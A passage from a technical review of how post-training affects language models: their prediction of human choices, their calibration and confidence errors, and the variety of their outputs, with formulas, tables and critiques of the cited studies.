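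Post-training changes which response a model ranks as most likely, as well as how confident it is. On the experiments with discrete options, post-trained models named the participant's actual choice less often than base models did. Excess confidence alone would not cause this, because it can raise log loss without changing the model's top choice. Suppose 60 percent of participants choose the left option. A base model that assigns it a probability of 0.6 has an average log loss of about 0.67, and a model that assigns it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.98, but both would name the left option if they had to guess.

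The largest gaps were in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models have the most predictive accuracy to lose on language because they are already models of human language. In reasoning tasks, people rely on rules of thumb and make characteristic mistakes. They suggest that base models may have picked up these patterns from human text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. Such training can thus make a model better at solving a logic problem but worse at predicting a participant's answer. Adding details such as the participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt hardly helped, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02.

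### Where the assistant predicts people better

Post-training makes models worse at predicting some kinds of decisions, but not all. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. They correlated the probabilities that each model gave to the permitted answers with what people did. After they excluded pairs that gave too little probability to the permitted answers or in which neither model predicted well, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22.

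These differences are not always small. In bargaining, the median gap between the two correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for models with at least 14 billion. The size of these gaps can't be compared directly with the Psych-201 result, which was measured in log loss.

The result reversed in games that people play only once, where the post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons. It also won 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The same reversal happened within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models led 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models led 82 to 4 from the second round on.

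Shapira and colleagues think that post-trained models predict that people will behave as people should. These predictions are accurate when people roughly do so, but after a few rounds people start to retaliate, bluff and return favors. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with it than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28 on average).

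However, the explanation conflates two meanings of "should". The researchers say that human raters reward cooperative and fair answers, but the equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to betray the other player, which is neither cooperative nor fair. The results for one-shot games fit a shift towards textbook answers better than a shift towards behavior that raters approve of.

The reversal is evidence against the simplest explanation of the loss, that fine-tuning just damages the network. General damage should make the network worse at predicting people in every setting.

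Opinion surveys are another, weaker exception. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model and the versions after each stage of post-training (imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning). They asked each version what share of people would choose each answer to a survey question. Post-training brought the stated shares closer to the real ones on the World Values Survey, but moved them further away on a survey about science and health and on a set of American opinion polls.

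The researchers suspect that the post-training data reflect the worldwide population of the World Values Survey better than the populations of the other two surveys. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since the science survey covers over 140 countries and the World Values Survey covers 66. The evidence is also thin, because they tested on a tenth of the questions, only about four of which came from the World Values Survey.

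How well a model predicts survey results also depends on how its prediction is obtained. The share of people that a model states in an answer is a different quantity from the probability it gives to the next token. Kambhatla and colleagues tested five main models, all of them post-trained, and the shares these models stated matched the survey results with an average score of 80 out of 100. When the researchers instead asked a model the question five times and counted its answers, the average was 64. Five answers give only a rough distribution, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, the gap suggests that an assistant can estimate people's opinions more accurately than its own answers reflect them. A survey firm might be satisfied with an assistant that gives good estimates when asked, even if its token probabilities are a poor model of the respondents.

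### Fine-tuning on what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) had already shown, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, that fine-tuning a network on people's choices makes it better at predicting people. Fine-tuning as such therefore does not make networks worse at this. They created their model, Centaur, by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments.

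The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained only small sets of new ones, called low-rank adapters, which amounted to 0.15 percent of the original number. Removing the adapters restores the starting network. This also bears on the argument about capacity, because a network can sometimes learn a new task with very little extra storage. It is unclear whether so small an addition would be enough for a modern assistant.

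Binz and colleagues held back some participants' data for testing. On that data, Centaur had an average log loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the adapters. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a participant actually made, while Llama assigned about 56 percent. Centaur also beat specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

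The improvement carried over to new tasks. Centaur's training data included an experiment about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur also predicted people better than Llama in a version about magic carpets (0.51 against 0.63). It did better on logical reasoning too (1.65 against 1.92), although the researchers had excluded all such experiments from the training data. On Psych-201 experiments outside its training data, Centaur improved on its base model by an average d of 0.28, about twice the size of the decline for reasoning models on the same dataset.

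Centaur's results on unfamiliar experiments probably depend on its size. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen smaller base models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same data. All fourteen beat the study's best model without fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 unfamiliar ones. Training on human choices therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions in new situations, although fine-tuning did not necessarily harm the other eleven models, most of which were much smaller than the Qwen3 model.

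People tend to repeat themselves, so such a model could predict well by continuing a participant's earlier pattern without using the task at all. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed about three quarters of the models' gains from training, so earlier choices alone do not explain the results. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur models behavior without cognition. That objection matters for psychology, but a predictor is judged only by the accuracy of its predictions.

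Surveys give a similar result. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained base models to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as people in the southern United States. The reference distribution is the share of the group that chose each answer, and training minimizes the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from it.

Each model's score was the distance between its predictions and people's real answers. The distance is zero for a perfect match and depends on how far apart the answers are on the scale, so confusing "very likely" with "somewhat likely" adds less to it than confusing "very likely" with "very unlikely". On questions about topics outside the training data, fine-tuning reduced the distance for Llama 3 70B from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094. On a survey by a different institution, the distance fell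 from 0.160 to 0.096. Two samples of real respondents differed by about 0.03, so the model's predictions could still improve.

Centaur's training closely resembles the imitation stage of an assistant's training. Both minimize the log loss only on selected tokens. They differ mainly in the target, which is good answers for an assistant and whatever the participants did, mistakes included, for Centaur. Training on human behavior improved Centaur's predictions of people, so fine-tuning a base model does not have to make it a worse predictor of people. The comparison with assistants is not controlled, though, because assistants usually go through preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well, and their developers often change all the parameters. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's performance on standard benchmarks remained stable, but those benchmarks mostly test answers, not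 the probability of ordinary text. They therefore do not show that Centaur still predicts web pages as well as Llama does.

Training a model on correct answers can predict people better than training it on their behavior. *HumanDec* (2026), a study of how people classify pictures, compares training on the correct labels with training on people's choices. Training on the correct labels generally gave lower log loss over all human responses to one set of images. This makes sense if people are usually right, much as post-trained models predicted people well in one-shot games. Training on people's choices, however, more often identified which wrong category a person would pick.

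## Loss of calibration, and whether an assistant needs it

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. A model can make the best possible guess and still have too much or too little confidence in it.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

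$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 45 are right (75 percent), and 40 answers with 60 percent confidence, of which 24 are right (60 percent). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 9 percentage points on average.

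A forecast can have a low ECE without being useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because it doesn't separate the wet days from the dry ones.

The result also depends on what counts as confidence. It can be the probability of a single token, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, or the average probability of the tokens in a written answer. It can also be the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or a number the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct.

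### Why log loss rewards calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why prediction training tends to produce calibrated models. They imagine a model that is 70 percent confident on certain questions but right on only 60 percent of them. If we count each answer simply as right or wrong, the average log loss on these questions is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

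Lowering the confidence to 60 percent reduces the loss to about 0.673, without any new knowledge of the answers. Training that minimizes log loss should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The network writes one token at a time, however, so to make the adjustment it must estimate, before choosing its first word, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected calibration to fail when a model works out its answer step by step. They ran more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems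 first, they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even though many of the samples gave other answers.

A reward for good answers has a different effect. Suppose that answer A is right in 60 percent of similar cases and answer B in the other 40 percent, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that gives A with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

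$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

This is highest when $p=1$, so the reward favors always answering A. The KL penalty in RLHF weakens this pressure without removing it. With that penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. For example, if the earlier model gave A and B their correct probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and these are also their average rewards, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of A rises to about 92 percent.

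Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't reward calibration either. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, the reward depends only on correctness, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether or not the model was confident. DPO's loss keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so it has no natural stopping point for a pair of answers unless the data contain conflicting judgments of that pair.

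### Measurements before and after post-training

Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are an early, well-known illustration of the change. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. It recorded the probability the model gave to each answer choice, A to D, grouped the answers by probability, and plotted how often the answers in each group were right. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

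The loss of calibration did not come with a general loss of knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams, the two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average. But the plots cover only one model, and OpenAI did not disclose the details of its training.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison for open models. The researchers put 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, to five base models and their fine-tuned versions. They measured a model's confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95 percent. The table below uses the paper's main comparison of the five pairs. The shares in the third column are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

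| Model (base → fine-tuned) | Wrong answers at 95%+ confidence | Share of 95%+ answers that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

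The number of confident wrong answers rose between 10-fold and 35-fold, but this somewhat overstates the change because the fine-tuned models also gave many more right answers with high confidence. The share of confident answers that were right is a better measure. Answers that the base models gave with at least 95 percent confidence were right about as often as that confidence implied, while about a quarter of such answers from three of the fine-tuned models were wrong.

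The accuracy figures in the same comparison can't all be right, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Overall, the fine-tuned models are 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models, but a breakdown in the appendix shows fine-tuned models doing better on both sets of questions. The rise in confident errors appears in both the comparison and the appendix, though, and two people who checked 500 of these errors by hand confirmed 493 as real mistakes.

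### Separating the weights from the prompt

Users normally talk to an assistant in the chat format used in its post-training. The format itself could make a model more confident, even if its parameters had not become worse calibrated.

Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three fine-tuned models a bare question followed by "A:". Mistral 7B made 864 confident errors, compared with 1,630 in the chat format and 63 for its base model. The corresponding numbers were 378, 924 and 92 for Qwen3 8B, and 108, 637 and 18 for Llama 3 8B. Without the chat format, the fine-tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base models.

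They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support a weaker conclusion. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the extra errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3 and 85 percent for Llama. The base models also saw an instruction and two worked examples that the bare prompt lacked, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the weights.

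Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a cleaner test on MMLU. They gave six base models and their fine-tuned versions the same plain prompt, then tested the fine-tuned versions again in the chat format. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the fine-tuned models with the plain prompt, and 0.22 with the chat format, so most of the loss came from the change in weights rather than the format. With the plain prompt, the fine-tuned models were 3.7 points more accurate than the base models, so the loss of calibration again did not come from a loss of knowledge.

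Several stages of training contribute to the loss of calibration. Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 8B from its base model and counted 63 confident errors at the start, 258 after imitation, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Over the same stages, the share of confident answers that were right fell from about 96 to 92, 88 and 87 percent. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the base and imitation versions were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because imitation still uses log loss. But log loss rewards calibration only on the training text, which may explain why imitation made Tülu 3 somewhat overconfident about obscure facts.

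Post-training usually makes calibration worse, but not always. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured confidence on TriviaQA by asking each question ten times. GLM-Z1-32B, trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.120, compared with 0.146 for its base model. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone had an ECE 0.042 higher than its base model's. A handful of models is too few to show which part of post-training protects calibration.

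### Choosing an answer is not predicting one

A serious objection to reading these measurements as a loss of knowledge is that they equate the probability that a model will give an answer with its estimate of the probability that the answer is true. That makes sense for a predictor, but not for a system that chooses answers. A person who is 80 percent sure that the answer to a question is yes, and may say only yes or no, should say yes every time.

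Suppose that "yes" is right for 80 percent of a group of similar questions. A model that says "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent of the time, at random, is right in

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$$

of cases. A model that always says "yes" is right in 80 percent. The calibration plot would nevertheless show the random model as perfectly calibrated and the consistent one as overconfident by 20 points. Most people would prefer the consistent model as an assistant, ideally one that says "probably yes".

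This objection is right about what the token probabilities measure, and it fits an early result. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. A higher temperature brings the probabilities of the options for each token closer together without changing their order. At 2.5, for example, a probability of 95 percent against a single alternative becomes about 76 percent. Because the same temperature worked for all the tasks, the model's probabilities must still have contained useful information about which answers were doubtful.

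The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change could not repair. Some newer results point that way. Huang and colleagues took the answers that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B gave with at least 95 percent confidence and discarded the least confident fifth. Accuracy rose only from 74.6 to 77.7 percent. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 73.8 to 79.3 percent. Lowering all these confidence scores could correct their average, but the scores would still barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

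Asking repeatedly did not help much either. Huang and colleagues measured how well disagreement between repeated answers identified errors, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Base models scored 0.78 and fine-tuned ones 0.51. A system that always picks the same answer would be expected to score about 0.5. Users can no longer detect such a system's uncertainty by comparing its answers, so it has to express that uncertainty in some other way.

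### Confidence stated in words

A user can instead ask the assistant how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that for RLHF models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, these stated confidences were better calibrated than the token probabilities. Asking for several possible answers before the confidence score improved calibration further. Combined with a temperature adjustment, this method often reduced the ECE by more than half. The result supports the objection, because an assistant whose token probabilities looked overconfident could still give a better estimate in words.

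But that study compared two ways of reading an assistant's confidence, so it did not show that the assistant's stated confidence is as well calibrated as its base model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models by asking whether a given answer was true, how likely it was to be right as a percentage, and where confidence in it fell on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For all six pairs of models and all three methods, the base model was better calibrated than the fine-tuned model in its chat format. For the percentage question, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for fine-tuned ones.

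These errors are large partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, not just the one the model would have chosen. A model that expresses 90 percent confidence in every option will be wrong about three of the four. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuned models are bad at expressing doubt about wrong answers, but it does not measure how far users can trust the answers that models choose themselves.

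Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented the same answer either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. When the answer appeared as their own, the models were on average 18 points more confident when giving a percentage and 27 points more confident on the verbal scale. This bias is hard to defend because the researchers had inserted every option into the assistant's turn, including the wrong ones, so an answer's position there was no evidence that it was right. The extra confidence might be reasonable if the models had worked out the answer themselves. Moving the answer into the user's turn reduced the calibration error without any retraining.

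Better information about accuracy may still exist inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in the network's internal numbers that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was right. This pattern was almost unrelated to the one that determined the model's stated confidence (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Adjusting the network's internal activity to match the accuracy estimate improved the stated confidence. At least in the models studied, the problem therefore looks more like a failure to report knowledge than a lack of it.

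### When poor calibration is a fault in an assistant

People who ask questions need to know when to check an answer. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, notes that users care about how well a model expresses uncertainty as well as how accurate it is. Askell and colleagues, in their early description of a good assistant, already included calibrated confidence as part of honesty. Being wrong a quarter of the time when it says it is 95 percent sure therefore makes a model a worse assistant, even if nobody cares how well it predicts text.

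This can matter a lot under the scoring rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than $t$. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If this rule is applied to the counts from Huang and colleagues, and an answer is accepted whenever the model's confidence is at least 95 percent, the base version of Qwen3 8B would earn an average of about 0.74 points per accepted answer, while the fine-tuned version would lose about 1.56.

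In this example, the user reads token probabilities. Some companies might use these probabilities to decide which answers a person should review, and for them the loss of calibration is a practical fault. Someone who reads only the assistant's replies needs those replies to be reliable, but isn't harmed by overconfident token probabilities if the replies express doubt accurately.

One kind of calibration can be undesirable in an assistant. A base model with no information about somebody's birthday might assign equal probability to all 365 dates. Those probabilities would be well calibrated, since each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but any date the model wrote would almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training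 data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

An assistant can avoid factual errors by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of answers, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It never makes a factual error, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) suggests that post-training reduces false statements at the expense of calibration. It adds that the GPT-4 calibration plots come from multiple-choice tests, which do not measure this kind of calibration. Some loss of calibration as a text generator is therefore an improvement in an assistant, as long as the assistant also says "I don't know" more often.

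Current tests often discourage assistants from admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with even a small chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train assistants to guess, even though this may serve users less well.

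### How far the two standards conflict

An assistant can choose firmly and still report its confidence accurately. Suppose that it gives an answer and a stated confidence $c$, and receives the reward

$$R=a-(a-c)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $c=p$, and it is then equal to $p^2$. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the assistant states 60 percent, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the assistant also does best by always choosing the answer most likely to be right. Such a reward pays for good choices and for honest confidence.

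Getting a model to learn this is harder than writing down the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models mostly state confidence values within a narrow range, so they rarely try others during reinforcement learning. The researchers added an imitation stage, CalibSFT, that teaches a model to use the full range before reinforcement learning begins. It improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried and did not reduce accuracy.

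Blending a base model with its fine-tuned version is a cheaper remedy. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the parameters of the two networks without any further training. In its simplest form, the blend is

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for a network's parameters. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Their main results use a slightly different formula that follows a curve between the two networks, but the straight-line version gave similar results. These are the figures for Gemma 3 12B, with accuracy and ECE measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

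| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | ECE | Instruction-following score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The blend with $\lambda=0.4$ was more accurate than both original models, and its calibration error was less than half that of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on this test therefore did not require its loss of calibration. Hu and colleagues found similar blends of other models, although the gains in accuracy were sometimes small.

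However, the same blend was much worse as an assistant in other ways. It followed instructions about half as well as the fine-tuned model, and its score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell back to the base model's level. At $\lambda=0.9$, Gemma followed instructions almost as well as the fine-tuned model and was still somewhat more accurate and better calibrated, but its safety score fell by 28 points. The losses also vary between models. At the same $\lambda$, Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score fell from 73.0 to 39.2 percent.

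These results suggest that the two standards conflict less over calibration than a comparison of the original models implies, but that blending is a crude way to reconcile them because it weakens everything post-training changed, including the ability to follow instructions and avoid toxic language. Training aimed at confidence alone is a better test of whether an assistant has to give up calibration, and the results with CalibSFT suggest that it doesn't, at least for the confidence it states in words.

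## Loss of variety, and whether an assistant needs it

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when someone sends it the same prompt many times. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will give that answer nearly every time, so overconfidence and loss of variety often go together. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the example of a request for a summer destination in the United States. A base model may name a different place on each attempt, while its fine-tuned version often repeats the same one.

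### Wording, meaning and correct answers

Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, as "Try Yellowstone" and "I'd suggest Yellowstone" do. Answers can also differ in meaning without all being correct. If a model names 2, 7 and 9 when asked for a prime number, the three answers are different, but 9 is not prime.

Researchers measure variety in wording by counting distinct short sequences of words, with an adjustment for length. For variety in meaning, they use another network that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity of $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$ is then one minus their average similarity:

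$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A related measure, the Vendi Score, expresses variety as an effective number of different answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. If the sixteen fall into four unrelated groups of four identical answers, the score is 4. Researchers measure variety among correct answers by discarding the wrong ones and applying the same formulas to the rest.

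People often call the loss of variety "mode collapse". A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and the term first described image generators that produced only a few kinds of picture. The writer Gwern and the pseudonymous writer janus used it for language models in posts from 2022, which are listed in an *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* on Gwern's website. Wang and colleagues define it as the tendency of fine-tuning to reduce uncertainty about the next token by concentrating probability on fewer tokens. "Collapse" can be an exaggeration, because the other answers are often still possible, only rare.

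### How much variety Olmo 3 loses at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues traced where variety is lost in three branches of post-training from one Olmo 3 base model. They tested 13 saved versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and conversations about contested topics. They drew 16 outputs per prompt from each version, using the same sampling settings throughout, and compared only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

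The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety and averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Branch | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The first two branches use the same three methods but lose their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The reasoning branch imitates answers from only two models, while the direct branch imitates a wider range. However, the direct branch's imitation stage started from the reasoning model, which had already lost most of its variety, and recovered a median of 40 percent of the loss. Because the branches differ in starting point as well as data, comparing them does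 not isolate the effect of the data.

The 93 percent is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety. Most of the models in that branch had changed little in other ways too, and a model that still behaves much like the base model will keep most of its variety. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, these models answered 50 to 61 percent correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the final reasoning model.

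Variety in wording can rise while variety in meaning falls. On story prompts, the reasoning model scored 0.80 for variety in wording, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but only 0.20 for variety in meaning, compared with 0.54. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites work by Patel and colleagues that found, by contrast, less varied words and sentence constructions in newer instruction-tuned models.

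Karouzos and colleagues also made the reasoning models answer without reasoning first. On one set of summaries, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on the other two sets. These figures suggest that skipping the reasoning can restore some variety, although the paper concludes that it never does. But the summaries became much worse. On the first set, the share that a judging model preferred to a reference summary dropped from 38.2 to 12.5 percent, so much of the recovered variety may have come from poor summaries.

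### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Suppose someone asks a base model for 17 × 24 sixteen times, and it answers 408 eight times and gives eight different wrong numbers. An assistant that answers 408 every time has less variety, but the only answers lost are wrong ones.

To find out how much of the loss is of this harmless kind, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity twice, once over all outputs and once over the correct ones. The part of the drop that remains among correct outputs is genuine narrowing. On IFEval, where a response must meet precise constraints such as a word limit, this part was 83.4 percent. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was less than 10 percent. The figures for the final model of the direct branch show the contrast:

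| | IFEval: base → final | HumanEval: base → final |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of all outputs | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.411 → 0.093 |
| Diversity of correct outputs | 0.333 → 0.155 | 0.123 → 0.091 |

There are many acceptable ways to write a short text that meets a word limit, and the final model uses fewer of them. The base model's programs varied a lot mainly because most of them didn't work.

The HumanEval result is less secure than the IFEval one. Even with 16 attempts, the base model solved only about 14 percent of the 164 problems, so its correct programs cover a small, probably easy subset. An embedding may also miss differences in how two programs work. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, 38 percent of the drop in diversity was genuine narrowing by the embedding measure. A direct comparison of program structure showed a larger change, with diversity among working programs falling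 from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the reasoning model.

Other research suggests that fine-tuning can increase useful variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only outputs that reach a quality threshold. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models and models trained only by imitation, although their outputs as a whole were often less diverse. This is compatible with the narrowing on IFEval, because a model can produce more distinct good answers even if its good answers are more alike on average. Suppose a base model writes ten different slogans, two of them usable, and an assistant writes ten usable slogans based on three ideas. The assistant's slogans are more alike, but the user gets three usable ideas instead of two.

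### Better answers that resemble each other

Stories have no correct answer, so the Olmo 3 study used GPT-4.1-mini to judge their quality. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, while the stories from each of the two fully post-trained models amounted to 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1-mini preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's 97.3 percent of the time. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

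Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that language models are imperfect judges of creative writing. The judge also saw only one story from each model, so it could not penalize a model for writing much the same story sixteen times.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B. They sampled ten answers to each open-ended request, taken from real chats, grouped those with equivalent meanings, and scored every answer's quality with a reward model.

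| | Groups among ten answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (fine-tuned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model is reported to be 3.15 times more diverse, and the fine-tuned model to have 5.95 times higher quality. The quality ratio means little, because only differences between reward scores predict which answer people will choose. Adding 10 to every score would leave those predictions unchanged but reduce the ratio to about 1.6. The difference in scores, 6.34, is more informative. Under the usual preference formula, with a gap that large, people would choose the higher-scoring answer more than 99 percent of the time.

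Wang and colleagues built BACo to get both variety and quality by switching between the base model and the fine-tuned model as it writes. In its best version, the fine-tuned model supplies the next token whenever its most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model supplies the token if its most likely choice has a low probability, which means many continuations are plausible. If that probability is high, the fine-tuned model supplies the token. Users can adjust the probability threshold to get more variety or more quality.

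Four annotators compared BACo with the fine-tuned model alone, using outputs with nearly the same average reward (5.85 and 5.93). On NoveltyBench, a test of variety, they rated the quality of BACo's answers 4.04 out of 5 and the fine-tuned model's 2.83. They also found BACo's sets of answers more diverse in 79 percent of comparisons. On ordinary chat requests BACo's lead was smaller, with quality ratings of 3.83 against 3.44 and more diverse answers in 64 percent of comparisons. A reward of 5.93 is well below the 7.62 in the earlier test, so the fine-tuned model may not have been at its best. Still, the result suggests that much of the loss of variety is unnecessary for good answers. Switching between two fine-tuned models in the same way brought almost no benefit, which indicates that the useful variety came from the base model.

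### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks need unpredictable answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four fine-tuned versions of each. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The fine-tuned models answered 7 far too often, as people also tend to. The base models' answers were much more evenly spread, although 7 was still the most common.

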